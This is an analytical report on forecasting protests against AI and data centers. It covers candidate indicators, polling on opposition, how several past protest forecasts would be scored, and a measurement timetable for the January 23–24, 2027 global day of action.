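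| Data center filings and hearings | Permit applications, board calendars | Months for filings, days or weeks for hearings | Residents often rally when a board schedules a vote | People testify instead of rallying | Conjectural |
| Layoffs blamed on AI | Company statements, layoff notices | Weeks or months | Past strikes over automation | Companies that blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway | Conjectural |
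| AI accidents | News, incident reports | Hours to weeks | Sudden triggers elsewhere, such as Brazil's bus fares | Most accidents lead to no protest | Borrowed |
| Endorsements by unions, churches or parties | Public statements | Weeks or months | Endorsers can supply members, staff and money | Signatures without any help | Conjectural |
| Coalitions between separate groups | Joint calls to protest | Weeks or months | Large coalitions organized the No Kings protests | Partners who want different things | Borrowed |
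| Repression | Arrest reports, refused permits | Days or weeks | More protest followed repression in Ukraine | Fear keeps people at home | Borrowed |
| Search interest | Google Trends | One to two weeks | Searches differed before American protests | People who search because of a news story | Tested |
| Polls | Surveys that repeat a question | Months, if any | Opposition and recorded protest both rose in 2026 | People who object but stay at home | Conjectural |

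Announcements are the best of these indicators for predicting days of action. They can show how many towns will take part but not how many people will attend. The lead time depends on the organizer. HumansFirst gave a month's notice, while the campaign behind the January 2027 protests issued a press release ten weeks ahead.

An increase in the number of groups may partly reflect activists changing causes. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) describes Saul Levin, a campaign director at the Green New Deal Network, a climate coalition that closed on December 31, 2025. Before it closed, Levin had started a chat group to help opponents of data centers organize, and by June 2026 it had about 350 members. Experienced organizers can make a new movement much more effective. But if a climate group renames itself and holds the same number of rallies, protest over data centers will increase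 without any rise in total protest.

*Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026) reports that conservative ranchers and farmers have joined left-leaning environmental groups in opposing data centers, out of concern for water and farmland. Agreeing on a demand is harder. More than 230 organizations have joined Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, in calling for a national halt to new data centers, but HumansFirst's leader doesn't support even local moratoriums. The two sides could oppose the same data center for years without marching together. A joint call to protest on a set date would therefore be a stronger signal of a surge than another long list of signatures.

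Endorsements vary just as much in how well they signal protest. *40 mayors join global movement to push back against data centers* (McDermott and Delgado, 2026) covers officials who may not need a march, since a mayor can often influence a project directly. Unions can be on either side. Building trades members work on a huge number of data centers, and Levy reports that union members often come to packed council meetings to defend a project. A forecaster should give little weight to a statement and much more to practical help, such as a church lending its hall or a union paying for buses.

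Splits among politicians may be another useful indicator, because they create an opening for protest, according to political opportunity theory. For example, President Trump said in August that he would "absolutely want" a big data center if he were a mayor or governor. But Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a fellow Republican, promised to take away the industry's tax break.

Filings and hearings are the most promising indicators of local protest, but they may look less accurate than they are. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) counts at least 1,500 data centers in development. Most new ones will be in rural areas, although 87 percent of existing ones are in urban areas. A hearing in a county without a newspaper might draw a rally that no dataset records, so a correct warning would be counted as a false alarm.

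Setbacks to data center construction are a weak signal of coming protest because they often result from opposition that already exists, and a canceled project gives residents nothing left to protest. Counts of these setbacks are already available, however. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports more setbacks in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

The evidence for treating layoffs as an indicator is mostly historical, and it is mixed. In *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?*, Weinberg cites the Luddites, British textile workers whose riots against new machines in the early 1800s led Parliament to send about 12,000 troops. In the early 1960s, many Americans feared that automation would keep unemployment high, but unemployment fell and the fear passed. Recent strikes by Hollywood workers, car workers and dockworkers were all partly about automation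 or AI, but they happened too far apart to become one movement. Weinberg argues that job losses could provoke a broader reaction than worries about privacy or the environment because they would affect every income group and both parties. But if the losses take many years to spread through the economy, too few people may be angry at the same time.

An incident can help forecasters predict later protests, but not the first one it causes. For example, the voice actors' protest in Mexico City followed a single incident. Forecasters can't know in advance which incident will cause a protest, so they might do better to estimate how often incidents lead to protests.

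The effect of repression on protest is hard to separate from the effect of whatever caused the protest. The arrests at Palantir's New York offices in June 2025 came less than three weeks before protests at its offices in four cities. But different groups organized the two actions, and Palantir was already a target because of its customers, so the arrests may not have spread the protest. Arrests also attract reporters, so recorded protest can rise after a crackdown even if the number of protests doesn't.

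Watching all ten indicators at once makes a false alarm more likely. If each gave a false alarm in 5 percent of quiet periods, independently of the others, there would be at least one false alarm in about 40 percent of quiet periods (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Anyone looking back after a surge would almost always find an indicator that had "predicted" it. In practice the indicators aren't independent, since one dramatic news story can increase searches, sign-ups and new groups in the same week. Three indicators that rise together may therefore be no stronger evidence than one.

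Forecasters should choose a few indicators in advance. Sign-ups are the obvious choice for forecasting days of action, and hearing dates are the obvious choice for local protest. Each should have to predict protest better than a forecast that repeats the latest count. A national test would take many years, because a year has only 13 four-week periods and few would contain a surge. Testing each of the 50 states separately gives 650 cases a year, although neighboring states that follow the same news don't provide fully independent evidence.

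### Widespread opposition and small marches

Polls are the easiest indicator to find and probably the least useful for predicting turnout. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of Americans surveyed in March 2026 opposed an AI data center in their area, including 48 percent who strongly opposed it. Only 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, 14 percent said they would support an AI data center in their community.

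The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, interviewed 3,424 adults from July 6 to 24, a period that included the July 18 protests. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53 percent were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier. About six in ten supported limiting the number of new data centers. Fifty-three percent of all American adults would be nearly 140 million people, compared with perhaps 3,200 who protested on July 18.

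The gap between concern and protest is at least as large for AI itself. In October, 57 percent of Americans said that AI was bad for society, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Two thirds saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, and a third saw a high risk of human extinction. A third of American adults is more than 80 million people, yet protests over AI development have drawn hundreds at most.

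This may be partly because many people hold these opinions lightly. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that few people say they know a lot about data centers. People also object for different reasons. In a follow-up survey by Gallup, half of the opponents mentioned the use of water, energy or other resources, and only a small share mentioned AI. Someone who worries about an electricity bill has little reason to join a march to halt AI development.

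Opponents can also vote, which takes less effort than attending a rally and has a more direct effect. Hatfield reports that people in at least 38 jurisdictions voted to limit or ban data centers in the November midterms.

Opinion did change during 2026. The Pew Research Center asked the same questions in January and again from July 20 to August 9, when it surveyed 10,548 adults. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, gives the results:

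| Share who say data centers are mostly bad for | January | July–August | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors' quality of life | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Household energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 |

Recorded demonstrations doubled in April, between the two surveys, so the results can't show whether opinion changed before protest or after it, though a monthly survey could. Comparing different polls wouldn't settle this, because they use different questions. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) gives a lower figure for August than Gallup gave for March, but that doesn't mean opposition fell.

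Poll questions about action would be more useful than questions about opinion. Rogers describes an experiment in which Social Change Lab, a research group, tested 11 arguments about AI with 3,467 people to see which ones move people from concern to action. A regular poll could ask whether anyone the respondent knows has invited them to a protest against a data center. The share who say yes might rise weeks before a surge, since many people protest only when someone asks them to.

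### Forecasts already made

Several people forecast large protests against AI before data centers became the main cause of such protests. Some of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people.

| Forecast | Made in | Probability | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protest of 10,000 people against AGI before 2025 | Question open in November 2024 | 5% | Deadline passed; no such protest known |
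| A protest of 100,000 people against AGI before 2030 | Question open in April and December 2025 | 19%, then 20% | Open |
| A protest of 10,000 people against AI in Washington in late 2026 | April 2025 | None given | Open until December 31; no such protest known |
| A flashpoint that moves millions to protest within two years | July 2025 | 33% | Open until July 2027 |
| More data center demonstrations before the midterms | May 2026 | None given | Right if July 18 counts, otherwise unclear |
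| Data centers as a defining issue in the midterms | July 2026 | None given | Too vague to score |

The first two come from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events and the price serves as a probability. The prices are weak evidence because so few people had traded. *Will a protest attracting 10,000 participants against AGI development occur before 2025?* stood at 5 percent with eight traders, and *Will a protest attracting 100,000 participants against AGI development occur before 2030?* stood at 20 percent with ten. The second price had been 19 percent eight months earlier, so it hardly moved during 2025.

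The rules for both questions conflict if no such protest takes place, which is the most likely outcome. One rule resolves the question as "no", while the other voids it because no credible source can document a protest that never happened. A forecaster who gave such a protest a 5 percent chance would earn an excellent Brier score of 0.0025 under the first rule and no score under the second. The rules also accept organizers' statements as evidence of crowd size, although organizers tend to exaggerate.

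Manifold's *We will see a 100k person anti-AI protest before 2030* is a looser question and has more serious problems. One commenter asked whether a protest of 200,000 people against Trump would count if one of their complaints was that he had used a deepfake. The same person asked about car workers protesting against new robots, and another asked about the Hollywood actors' strikes. The answers could decide the result. For example, the third No Kings day drew millions of people, so if a few speeches about AI were enough, the question might already have resolved as "yes".

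In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, many people in late 2026 fear that the next AI systems will take their jobs, and "there is a 10,000 person anti-AI protest in DC". The scenario specifies the protest's size, place and period, but not its probability. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the scenario follows the timeline one of its authors considered most likely, although that author's median estimate had already moved to a later year. Readers therefore can't tell whether its authors gave the protest an 80 percent or a 10 percent chance, and nobody can score the forecast if the protest doesn't happen.

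The July 2025 roundup of AI protests gave a 33 percent probability, followed by a question mark, to a flashpoint that would leave millions of people worldwide "angry enough to lend their voice to protests" against increasingly powerful AI. It is unclear what would count as such an event. The roundup listed large-scale job replacement, or possibly a government surveillance program, as the most likely trigger.

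If only marchers count, no protest against AI so far has come close to a surge. But *Action Against Data Centers Goes Europe-Wide This Weekend* (Turki 2026) also covers petitions and phone campaigns, and reports that one German group collected more than 160,000 signatures over the summer against weaker rules for data centers. A dozen petitions of that size would total almost two million signatures, though it would be debatable whether the signers were protesting against "increasingly powerful AI" or against wasted electricity.

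Suppose that nothing has met the forecast yet and that the risk is spread evenly over the two years. About seven and a half months remain, so the chance left is

1 − 0.67^(7.5/24) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percent. The compiler might put it higher, having expected opposition to keep growing.

Traders in 2025 also expected jobs to be the main cause. In August of that year, Manifold's *What will the dominant theme(s) of the first AI protest* gave job displacement a 45 percent chance of being the theme of the first AI protest with more than 100,000 people. Surveillance had 13 percent, human extinction 5 percent, and "other" 21 percent. Data centers, the target of the movement that grew in 2026, were not on the list. No protest of that size has happened, so the traders could still be right.

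Forecasts from 2026 were made closer to the events they predict but are no easier to score. Gallup expected proposed data centers to "spur grassroots activism", which was already happening. ACLED expected more demonstrations before the midterms but gave no number. Amy Kremer of HumansFirst told Reuters that data centers would be a defining issue in the midterms and the 2028 presidential race. People could cite the 38 local votes as proof that she was right, or point out that most voters had no such measure on their ballot. Weinberg wrote only that sustained protests and strikes "could follow" if AI destroyed jobs quickly and Washington did nothing, which is consistent with any outcome.

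A scorable forecasting question would specify the evidence to be used and settle likely disputes in advance. One such question would be: "In 2027, will at least 10,000 people attend a single protest in one city on one day, with organizers whose written demands include a limit on AI development? Attendance is the median of all published estimates by police, researchers and news organizations. If no such estimate has been published by January 31, 2028, the answer is no."

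### A test on January 23 and 24, 2027

Down With Data Centers has called for protests around the world on the weekend of January 23–24, 2027. Its *Join a global action against Data Centers* invites people to host actions and list them on a map. The campaign's stated ambition is a protest in every country and at every existing or planned data center. In the title of its November 15 press release, it promised action only in "dozens of countries". At the time, it claimed support in nineteen. Under the Crowd Counting Consortium's rule, "dozens" means at least 24, so the promise is specific enough to check.

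The organizers announced the protests again on December 5 in Common Dreams' *Down With Data Centers* (2026), seven weeks ahead. That gives researchers enough time to write down their forecasts.

Forecasters can practice on a similar campaign by Stop Dirty Data Centres, an alliance of more than 100 European groups that held days of action on November 6 and 7, 2026. Turki reported plans in at least nine capitals, and Euronews' *Protests across Europe to call for freeze on new large data centres* (2026) presented the campaign as the American backlash reaching Europe. The organizers' list of events shows why counting rules matter. It included a photo shoot with placards at a London building site on November 1, which was a small protest but took place before the days of action, and a November 5 event in a university room in Linz, Austria, which was probably not a protest. In Berlin, a rally on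 Friday would count, but a conference the next day would not. Checking the whole list now would show what share of such entries become protests.

For January, researchers should keep this timetable:

| Date | What to record |
|---|---|
| Every Saturday from December 12 | A copy of the map, with each action's place, time, type and host organization |
| From January 2 | Search interest in cities with a listed action and in similar cities without one |
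| January 22 | The final list, the counting rules and all forecasts, published together |
| January 23–24 | Photographs and crowd counts from a random sample of listed actions |
| February 2 | ACLED's first figures for the weekend, if it keeps to its usual schedule |
| February 21 | Local protests in the four weeks after the weekend |
| April 30 | A final count that includes late reports |

The weekly copies matter because websites change and organizers may delete canceled actions. The copies would also show how sign-ups grow over time. If half of the sign-ups arrive in the last week, a count taken a month before a later day of action is likely to be far below the final total. Researchers don't need the names of individual hosts and shouldn't keep them.

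An action should count only if it involves at least three people in a public place on one of the two dates, local time. The campaign opposes "Data centers, Big Tech and AI", which is closer to the narrow definition than HumansFirst's demands were, but a slogan against AI isn't a request to a government or company to limit it. Coders should therefore put every action in the broad count and add it to the narrow one only if the local organizers request such limits in their own flyer or statement.

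Forecasts should cover the number of countries with at least one confirmed protest, the number of protests, the typical and largest crowd sizes, and total attendance. Earlier days of action provide a baseline. If the final list has 200 actions and researchers confirm about three quarters of them, as ACLED did for No Kings, there would be 150 protests. If those drew an average of 22 people, as the five known crowds did on July 18, total attendance would be 3,300. The confirmation rate and the average crowd size both come from American protests, so the November results from Europe should replace them where possible. Total attendance of 3,000 would be an ordinary result, however many countries took part, and 30,000 would be far above the baseline.

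After the weekend, researchers should mark each listed action as confirmed, canceled, moved or unknown. Counting unknown actions as canceled would underestimate the total, and counting them as confirmed would overestimate it. The random sample helps with this. If observers visit 60 randomly chosen actions and find protests at 45, the share for the whole list is probably between 64 and 86 percent. If news outlets reported 18 of those 45 protests, the reporting probability for the weekend was about 40 percent. This would directly measure coverage of protests against data centers, although ordinary rallies probably get less coverage than a global campaign.

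The last step is to find out whether the weekend led to more protest. In the United States, researchers can apply the definition of a surge to January 25 through February 21, leaving out the weekend. They should also compare how much protest changed in counties that held an action with how much it changed in counties that had a proposed data center but no action. Comparing totals could mislead, because counties that took part were probably more active to begin with. If the numbers of events and counties both stay below their thresholds, the campaign will have produced a day of action but no surge in local protest.
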